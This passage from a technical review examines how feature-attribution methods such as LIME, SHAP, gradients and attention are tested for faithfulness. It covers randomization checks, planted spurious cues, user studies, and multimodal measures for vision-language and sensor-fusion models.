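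Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that useless explanations can pass these checks. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random noise each time would get an excellent score, because two maps of random noise have nothing in common. The checks therefore favour noisy methods, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

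A faithful map may also stay similar because scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so the lake should get a low score before and after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. According to a theorem in the paper, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron in the next layer when the weights are random. In ResNet-34, where some connections bypass the scrambled layer, the outputs before and after scrambling were still clearly correlated.

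Binder and colleagues also compared the scrambling test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which blurred patches replaced the highest-scoring regions. Guided Backpropagation did much better than three gradient methods on the removal test but worse than all three on the scrambling test. Removal tests have their own faults, so this result doesn't show which ranking is right. Either way, the recommendation to use scrambling only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass, seems sound. Dembinsky and colleagues still list the scrambling test in their review. They also mention a 2024 version by Hedström and colleagues that averages over noisy copies of the input, which should reduce the advantage of noisy methods.

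The 2018 experiments didn't include LIME or SHAP. A later study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), included both and again replaced trained weights with random ones. The methods it identifies as insensitive to the upper layers all change how signals pass back through the network, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't do. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method it compared passed a full scrambling test on synthetic images.

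LIME and KernelSHAP should almost automatically pass a test that checks whether their maps change when the network is scrambled, because they compute their scores from the model's outputs, which scrambling changes. Sampling different masks for the two maps makes them differ even more. A pass is therefore very weak evidence that either method is accurate. LIME's superpixels come from the image, not the model, so its map of a random network still follows the outlines of objects and may look meaningful.

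### Backgrounds that give the answer away

Planting a clue in the training data is a more demanding test, because the explanation has to identify that clue. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted all the birds in their training pictures onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers compared heat maps for 190 images with a mask that gives all the credit to the background. A second version of the mask weights each part of the background by the score it gets when no animal is in front of it. In both columns, 1 is a perfect match and random maps score almost 0.

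| Method | Match with the plain mask | Match with the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradients | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a background clue. But Guided Backpropagation, which had been insensitive to the scrambled weights, scored as well as KernelSHAP on the plain mask and better on the weighted one. A method can score well on the weighted mask by highlighting the same bamboo stems whether or not a dog is present. These scores are therefore only modest evidence that LIME and KernelSHAP had identified what the network used.

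The same study also flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For all methods tested, the map of a mislabelled image closely resembled the map from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so such maps would be of little use for finding labelling errors.

The background test has a further problem. If the background and the object both predict the label perfectly, nobody can be sure which one the network uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well when it saw only the animals. The correct map might therefore give the animals some credit, so the mask is not a reliable answer key. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which found that some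 methods tend to mark unimportant features as important.

### Making the planted clue the only one

Zhou and colleagues built image datasets in which only an added artefact predicts the label. They took photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, assigned the labels by coin toss and added an artefact to every image labelled "positive". The artefact was a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, or a stripe of shifted colours or random pixels. A network that ignores the artefact can only guess, so one that gets more than 95% of new images right must be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 passed this threshold.

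The measure of accuracy is the share of the map that falls inside the region F where the artefact can appear:

share(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|,

where s_i is the score of pixel i. F has to include places where the artefact could have been, because its absence is also a clue. If "positive" images have a watermark at the top and "negative" ones have it at the bottom, a network can classify every image by looking only at the top. The share should be close to 100% for all 70 networks.

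GradientSHAP did best of the five methods, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would give about 40%, so GradientSHAP got roughly halfway from random to perfect. This result doesn't necessarily apply to KernelSHAP. LIME, Grad-CAM and two gradient methods did worse, and no method came consistently close to 100%. LIME's results appear only as plots, without an average.

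Maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led to a "negative" prediction. Zhou and colleagues note that a method like LIME can easily cover a watermark but is much less likely to create one. KernelSHAP with a fixed filler has the same limitation. Someone who looks only at explanations of negative predictions could therefore miss the real reason for them. LIME may also miss faint artefacts, because its superpixel algorithm may not separate them from their surroundings. Users most need help with these, since they would probably notice an obvious artefact without a heat map.

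In another experiment, the original labels were partly informative. Suppose they are right for 80% of the images and the network classifies everything correctly by using the artefact. The artefact alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5, and adds at least 0.2 when the bird is already visible. Its Shapley value is then at least (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, or 70% of the total gain. As the labels became more informative, the share most methods gave the artefact didn't follow this prediction, and SHAP's did so only for watermarks. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning. But the calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one image, so a mismatch doesn't prove that SHAP's scores are wrong.

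### Planted words

For text, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so only the articles predicted the label. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, but in the first network, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention weight, so attention was almost useless as an explanation. Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, although they also tended to select articles that had been deliberately made uninformative.

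Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test on text in 2021, but it didn't include LIME or SHAP. They found that a method's success depended on the task, the planted signal and other properties of the dataset, according to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). A method that finds one planted word may therefore miss another.

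### Artificial images

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the software can draw the same bird without one of them. A tester can then measure how much the model's output depends on the beak without leaving a hole in the picture. This largely avoids the problem of what to fill the hole with, but it works only for images that a computer can redraw part by part.

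*AttributionLab* (2023) uses an entirely synthetic setting to guarantee a valid evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this setting may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them, and recommends it as a laboratory check before a method is put to use. A method that fails under these controlled conditions should be doubted unless there is a good reason for the failure, and one that passes still has to be tested on real inputs.

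### Clues that nobody mentioned

In all of these tests, the researcher knows where to look, but an engineer checking a hospital's model usually doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For an ordinary network, the figure had to be below 10%.

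They made three comparisons:

| Network | Image | What a good explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| relies on the tag | has the tag | highlight the tag |
| relies on the tag | has no tag | look different from an ordinary network's explanation |
| ordinary | has the tag | not highlight the tag |

The four attribution methods, all based on gradients, could detect the visible signals when the tester knew what to look for, but were less effective at detecting the blur. None could reliably reveal an unknown signal from images that didn't contain it. The methods also highlighted signals that the network didn't rely on.

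The second comparison is harsh because a network may react to a tag only when it is present, in which case a faithful explanation of an untagged X-ray would show nothing unusual. The failure would then come from explaining the wrong images and would affect SHAP and LIME too, although the study tested neither. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag, an engineer who explains 20 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to explain images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the scores for the class associated with it.

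False alarms may be less of a problem for removal methods, because the tag's exact Shapley value is zero if covering it never changes the output. However, to count as "ordinary" in this study, a network only had to keep its predicted class most of the time, so the tag could still have changed its output somewhat.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, a measurable difference between a sound model's explanations and a faulty model's helps an engineer only if she notices it and understands what it means.

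### Whether explanations help people

The 2020 study of debugging asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw its predictions with heat maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. These were the median ratings:

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
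|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants gave the model that relied on the background the same median rating as the sound model. They clearly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

In the 2022 study, 200 people did a similar task, and about half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. No explanation helped participants detect the model's reliance on a false clue if they had not been warned that there might be one. When they had been warned, there was evidence of a benefit only for a method that tests a concept the user names in advance, and only for visible clues.

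These results look very different from LIME's husky experiment, but there the false clue was snow, which was plainly visible and easy to suspect.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested understanding by asking about 1,150 people to study explanations and then predict how a classifier would label new images. Heat maps helped people recognise a biased classifier and learn how a network distinguished kinds of leaves, but did not help them understand a classifier's failures on ImageNet. A method's scores on standard faithfulness tests were a poor predictor of how much it helped people.

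Clinicians seem to face the same difficulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, which were supposed to reveal the bias, the drop was 9.1 points, but this small improvement was not statistically significant.

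Such experiments are still uncommon in medicine. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, examined 43 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 44% proposed any human-centred validation.

Ratings and predictions measure usefulness indirectly. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a more practical measure. Users see explanations of a faulty model and suggest repairs, such as removing certain features, and the researchers measure how much the repairs improve the model's test accuracy. A control group without explanations would be necessary, because users could spot many faults from the model's predictions alone.

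### From planted clues to large models

A planted clue is usually much simpler than anything a large pretrained model uses. It occupies one region, predicts the label perfectly and doesn't depend on the rest of the input. Tests with such clues rarely involve the redundancy and interactions found in the tennis example.

A poor result on a planted clue is therefore usually more informative than a good one. If a method puts only 69% of its scores in the right region when nothing else affects the prediction, it is unlikely to be more precise when several cues overlap. But a method can also do poorly because the planted clue suits it badly. LIME's superpixels, for example, can't isolate a gradual darkening of the image but may still work well for a racket.

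Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model. Developers would train a model on data with a known artefact and check that the method finds it. For a large vision-language model, they could fine-tune a copy on data containing the artefact, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. But the copy might handle the artefact differently from what it learned before.

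The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and build inputs with an obvious answer, as Baniecki and colleagues did for CLIP with images made up of four pictures. This tests the real pretrained model, but the tester no longer knows for certain what the model relies on.

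## Testing explanations of models that combine images and text

Researchers designed most removal tests and planted clues for a single kind of input. When a model takes both an image and text, they usually remove parts of one and leave the other intact, which can make a correct explanation look useless.

### When either input is enough

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the picture shows a racket or the caption mentions one, and 0 otherwise. For an input with both, deleting the racket patch leaves the output at 1 because the caption is still there. The deletion curve therefore averages 1, the worst possible result, even for an explanation that ranks the racket first. The insertion curve starts from a fully blurred picture with the caption in place, so it also stays at 1, the best possible result, whatever the order of the patches. Ky and colleagues derive both results for a model that can answer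 from either input alone. Subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average doesn't help, because every explanation, even a random one, then scores 0.

A flat curve can also have a different cause:

| What the model relies on | Racket patch removed | Word "racket" removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patch and the word together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the word only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

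Removing only the patch gives 1 in both of the last two rows, so it can't distinguish them. This matters for the tennis photograph, where Ky and colleagues treat the annotator's box around the racket as a perfect explanation and blame the test when deleting the box changes nothing. If the model answered from the question alone, the test result was correct, and the box was a plausible explanation that didn't reflect what the model used. Removing the patch and the word separately and then together would show whether this was the case.

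### Ranking methods by image and by text

Ky and colleagues looked for this problem in three vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and InternVL-3.5 (2 billion). Their appendix lists the older InternVL2 instead of InternVL-3.5. They used questions from RePOPE about whether an object is present, and multiple-choice questions from CVBench and MMStar. All three datasets are meant to exclude questions that a model can answer without the image.

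The comparison covers eight explanation methods and a random one. Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM use gradients. Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers, Grad×Rollout combines Rollout with gradients, and AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation for transformers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM were made for vision-language models. For each method, the researchers computed the insertion score minus the deletion score twice, once for image patches with the text intact and once for words with the image intact.

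The two rankings were unrelated. Their Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.06. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so about 17 were in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, and neither was statistically significant.

A method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the tests are faulty. But on Qwen2.5-VL, all nine methods scored between −0.005 and 0.008 on the image test on every dataset, so their order there is mostly noise.

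Redundancy probably isn't the whole explanation for the scores near zero. If blurring patches never changed Qwen's output, every question would score exactly 0, but the scores for random orders varied between questions about as much on Qwen as on the other two models. Blurring evidently had some effect, but it hardly mattered which patches were blurred first. The evidence may have been spread across the picture, or the heat maps may not have lined up with Qwen's patches.

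One of the text scores also looks wrong. A random order should average about 0, because inserting and deleting at random produce the same mixture of masks, but it averaged −0.63 for LLaVA on RePOPE. A fixed random seed could cause this. Nearly all RePOPE questions have the form "Is there a ... in the image?", so the same seed would remove their words in the same order. Whatever the cause, the text ranking for that model and dataset is hard to trust.

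### Measuring joint effects

The replacement that Ky and colleagues propose, called synergistic faithfulness, removes patches and words together and subtracts their separate effects. Let I_k and T_k be the highest-ranked share k of the patches and of the words. One part of the measure adds them to an empty input:

ins(k) = f(I_k and T_k) − f(I_k only) − f(T_k only) + f(nothing).

The other part removes them from the complete input:

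del(k) = f(without I_k and T_k) − f(without I_k) − f(without T_k) + f(everything).

The score averages both parts over all values of k:

F = ½ ∫₀¹ [ ins(k) + del(k) ] dk.

Each line has the same form as the bracket in the Shapley interaction index, with the top patches as one unit and the top words as the other. We can take three steps in the original racket example: nothing, the word with one patch, and everything.

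| Ranking of the patches | ins at each step | del at each step | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| racket patch first | 0, 0.6, 0.7 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.38 |
| court first | 0, 0.4, 0.7 | 0, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.32 |

The ranking with the racket patch first correctly scores higher. The two middle values average 0.45 for the racket patch and 0.25 for the court, and these averages are the patches' Shapley interactions with the word. The last step gives 0.7 for any ranking, so even a random explanation scores fairly high.

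With ten steps, the measure needs 62 model calls. It took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 seconds for the interaction index that Ky and colleagues used as a reference.

These are the average scores over the three models:

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
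| Input×Gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The three top-ranked methods all use attention. In a statistical model that allows for differences between questions, datasets and vision-language models, AttnLRP scores 0.029 above random, and LLaVA-CAM and TAM only 0.008 above it. With thousands of questions, even these small gaps are statistically significant. But scores for the same method had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14 across questions, so the ranking is little help in deciding which heat map to trust for one photograph.

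Rollout's lead over the random explanation also comes mostly from one model, InternVL. Averaged over the datasets, the lead was 0.07 on InternVL, 0.02 on LLaVA and less than 0.01 on Qwen. Implementation may have affected the results too, since Integrated Gradients used only five steps along its path.

Ky and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-CAM and TAM did badly because they highlight whatever stands out. When the question was how many scarves a picture showed, both methods highlighted a bright red mat. They had already done badly on the older image test, scoring below a random order in nine of twelve comparisons on LLaVA and InternVL. The Kendall correlation between the image ranking and the synergy ranking was −0.06 overall, but on InternVL it was between 0.5 and 0.7 on each dataset, so the image test was more informative there than the overall figure suggests.

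The benchmark didn't include SHAP or LIME. It also left out MultiSHAP and FIxLIP, which score interactions directly, because they would have needed too many model calls. The ranking is therefore no reason to prefer attention methods to any of these four. FIxLIP might well do better than the attention methods, since it estimates the kind of joint effect that the measure rewards.

### Does the new measure solve the problem?

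In the earlier example, the model accepts either the picture or the caption as evidence. Here the picture has a racket patch and a court patch, and the caption contains the words "racket" and "sunny". The output is 1 if the racket patch or the word "racket" is present, and 0 otherwise. With the complete input, the joint effect of image and text is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the two together produce no higher output than either alone. An explanation that ranks the two relevant units first reaches −1 at the middle step, while one that ranks them last is still at 0.

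| Test | Relevant units first | Irrelevant units first |
|---|---|---|
| deletion from the picture only (lower is better) | 1 | 1 |
| insertion into the picture only (higher is better) | 1 | 1 |
| synergistic faithfulness (higher is better) | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| deletion from both (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| insertion into both (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The single-modality tests can't distinguish the two explanations, and the wrong one scores better on synergistic faithfulness. If the model relies on the text alone, every explanation scores exactly 0 on this measure. The measure therefore fails in both situations that could explain the flat curve in the tennis example.

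The measure is arguably meant to find units that work together, which redundant units don't. That aim is reasonable, but it means a faithful method can score badly, so the name "synergistic faithfulness" overstates what is measured. Full redundancy is probably rare in this benchmark, because masking the question usually leaves the model with nothing to answer, and all the average scores were positive. Partial overlap would still lower the scores of methods that find it.

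Removing the top patches and words together, without subtracting their separate effects, gives the right result in the example. Ky and colleagues already compute these outputs as part of their measure, so reporting them separately would take no extra model calls.

The main evidence for the measure is a correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. Computing the index for every patch and word is impossible, so the researchers formed eight groups at each value of k: the top patches, the top words, and six groups that each mix some of the remaining patches and words. Eight groups give only 256 masks, so they could run the model on all of them.

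The reference therefore uses the same rankings as the measure it is supposed to check, and it also contains ins(k) and del(k). The index gives equal total weight to each of the seven possible numbers of background groups, while the measure uses only the two extremes, none and all six. A high correlation shows that these extremes can stand in for the full average, but it can't show that the index identifies faithful explanations.

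The correlation was almost as high for random explanations, at 0.90. This makes sense if the correlation mainly reflects differences between questions, since some need the image and text together more than others, whatever the explanation highlights. Validating a ranking of methods would require checking whether the measure and the index put different explanations of the same question in the same order.

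### Three principles for multimodal explanations

The position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* sets out general requirements instead of a single score. Its main illustration is an invented medical case in which a model receives a chest X-ray and clinical notes, but its diagnosis of pneumonia actually relies on the phrase "common cold" in the notes. Separate heat maps for the image and text highlight the lungs and several words, which suggests that the model used both.

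The paper's requirement of modality influence should catch this. Let Δf be the change in the output when a blank replaces one modality, and ΔE the change in that modality's explanation. The paper requires

ΔE ≥ α Δf − β

for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. An explanation must therefore respond if the model depends on the modality. But the formula sets no upper limit on ΔE. In the pneumonia case, blanking the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, so Δf is 0 and the misleading lung map satisfies the inequality however much it changes. The accompanying text does say that ΔE should be near 0 in such a case, which would need a second inequality. Someone also has to fix α and β in advance, because a large enough β makes the condition true for any explanation of a model with bounded outputs.

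The synergistic faithfulness requirement is different from the measure of the same name above. It applies the sufficiency test (keeping only the highlighted parts) and the comprehensiveness test (removing only those parts) to one modality at a time, leaving the others complete. If the caption alone is enough for the prediction, any selection of patches passes the sufficiency test and even the correct selection fails the comprehensiveness test, so this requirement is also unreliable when modalities are redundant.

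Unified stability requires that a small, meaning-preserving change to one input has little effect on the explanation of any input. The paper gives the example of a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle. A slight change to the image left the model's caption the same, but "memes" then scored higher than "puppy" or "labrador" in a concept-based explanation. As with other stability tests, this counts against the explanation only if the model still produced the caption in the same way.

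The paper also cites an experiment that bears more directly on attribution. Neo and colleagues removed image tokens from several vision-language models. Removing the tokens that covered an object generally harmed its identification more than removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. This is evidence against Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't show how SHAP or LIME would have done.

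*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* calls for artificial tasks in which researchers know how much each modality contributes. The either-or model is a very small example of such a task.

### VTRACE: dividing credit between image and text

A test that removes patches and words together needs a single ranking of both. *Tracing the Evidence* found that existing methods tend to rank words highest. In one example, where a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods had no image patches among their top ten tokens, while the paper's own method, VTRACE, had seven.

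VTRACE explains models that write out their reasoning before answering. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later token, and puts these estimates in a matrix W, scaled so that the largest is 1. Evidence can also reach the answer through intermediate words, so VTRACE adds up the paths of every length:

R = W + W² + W³ + ... = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

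where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because a token can affect only the tokens after it. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence. Direct contributions ranked the best patch showing it 164th out of 176, and following only the strongest path ranked it 51st. Adding up all paths moved it to second place.

VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that image and text get suitable shares of the total. It runs the model with the image removed, with the text removed and with both removed. If D is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the response, the image's Shapley value is

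φ_image = ½ ( D_image + D_both − D_text ),

and the formula for the text swaps the two modalities. This is the same split that gave the picture 0.35 and the text 0.55 in the racket example when the whole picture was one unit.

But this share can't distinguish redundancy from synergy. If either modality alone is enough, D_image and D_text are 0 and D_both is 1, so each modality gets half. If both are necessary, all three values are 1 and each modality still gets half. The quantity D_image + D_text − D_both is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. VTRACE already makes the model calls needed to compute it, so reporting it next to the share would require no extra calls.

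The tests in *Tracing the Evidence* used six visual reasoning benchmarks and compared VTRACE with seven other methods, mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B. When image and text tokens were removed in a single ranking, VTRACE had the best insertion and deletion results on all six benchmarks. The average improvement was 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion. The Shapley step contributed little of this:

| Version of VTRACE | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
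|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| without the Shapley step | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

The joint test deals with redundancy between image and text, but the original response is also a source of evidence. The test measures how likely the model is to write that response, and it keeps the earlier words visible when the model predicts each later one. If the reasoning already mentions a badge and a cap, the model can often predict the rest without the picture. The test also rescales every curve to run between 0 and 1, so a drop in likelihood from 0.90 to 0.85 looks the same as one from 0.90 to 0.10.

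The seven competitors do not include SHAP or LIME. The closest is ReAGent, which replaces words or patches and needs only the model's outputs. On MMStar, its joint insertion result was 0.371 and its deletion result 0.325, against 0.581 and 0.180 for VTRACE. If the words and patches were ranked at random, the insertion and deletion results should be roughly equal, so ReAGent may have been little better than random. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that rely on sampled replacements, though SHAP and LIME choose their masks differently.

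### Replacing one sensor

In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP on models that detect vehicles for self-driving cars from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distances with lasers). Their method, LMD, runs the model on the complete input, records how each non-linear layer behaves, such as which neurons are active, and then holds that behaviour fixed. This makes the network linear, so its output splits exactly into a camera part, a radar part and a remainder.

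To test the split, Park and colleagues replace the data from one sensor with data from an unrelated scene. Only the part credited to that sensor should change. When they replaced the radar data, LMD's radar part had a correlation of 0.05 with its original, and its camera part had a correlation of 1.00. The table shows the correlations for the sensor that was not replaced, using SHAP alone and SHAP combined with LMD.

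| Sensors | Replaced | Compared | SHAP | LMD with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| radar and camera | radar | camera | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| radar and camera | camera | radar | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | camera | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| LiDAR and camera | camera | LiDAR | 0.72 | 0.91 |

With all three sensors, SHAP scored 0.70 to 0.71 and the combination 0.88 to 0.96.

These figures are weak evidence against SHAP, because the test assumes that a sensor's contribution shouldn't depend on the others. For example, a detector might output 1 only if the camera and the radar both report a vehicle, computed as max(0, c + r − 1). When both do, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the radar data is replaced with data from an empty road, the camera can no longer trigger the detector, so its Shapley value correctly falls to 0. LMD gives the camera 1 before and after the change, because it keeps using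 the behaviour recorded on the original input. It scores perfectly on the test, but only by putting the interaction into the remainder, which is −1 in both cases.

The correlation of 1.00 therefore follows largely from how LMD works. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder contains interactions and that some vehicles can be detected from it alone when it is shown as a picture. Their test would suit a model that only adds up its sensors' contributions, but in any other model it penalizes SHAP for responding to interactions.

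They also object to the cost of exact Shapley values, but three whole sensors need only eight model calls.

### Audio, video and clinical data

There is much less evidence on inputs other than images with short texts. Kibria and colleagues reviewed research published between January 2020 and January 2024 and found that most studies concerned vision-language or language-only models and that the evaluation of multimodal explanations was largely unsystematic. The newer benchmarks don't provide the missing evidence. Ky and colleagues left out audio and video, and *Tracing the Evidence* lists reasoning over several images as not yet tested.

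Redundancy is likely to be at least as common in these settings. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, and subtitles repeat what people say. Removing one frame or muting one sentence may not change the model's output, even if the model used it. Tone of voice can also reverse the meaning of words. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* gives the example of a speaker who praises something sarcastically. A test that removes only the words would miss why the model classified the remark as negative.

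The same problem could arise for the patient in LEMON's clinical test whose notes already named the predicted condition. Removing that name and the highlighted region of the X-ray, first separately and then together, would be a better test than comparing the heat map with radiologists' markings. If the probability falls only when both are removed, the text and image gave the model the same evidence, and an explanation that credits both is right even though it would fail a test that removed only one.
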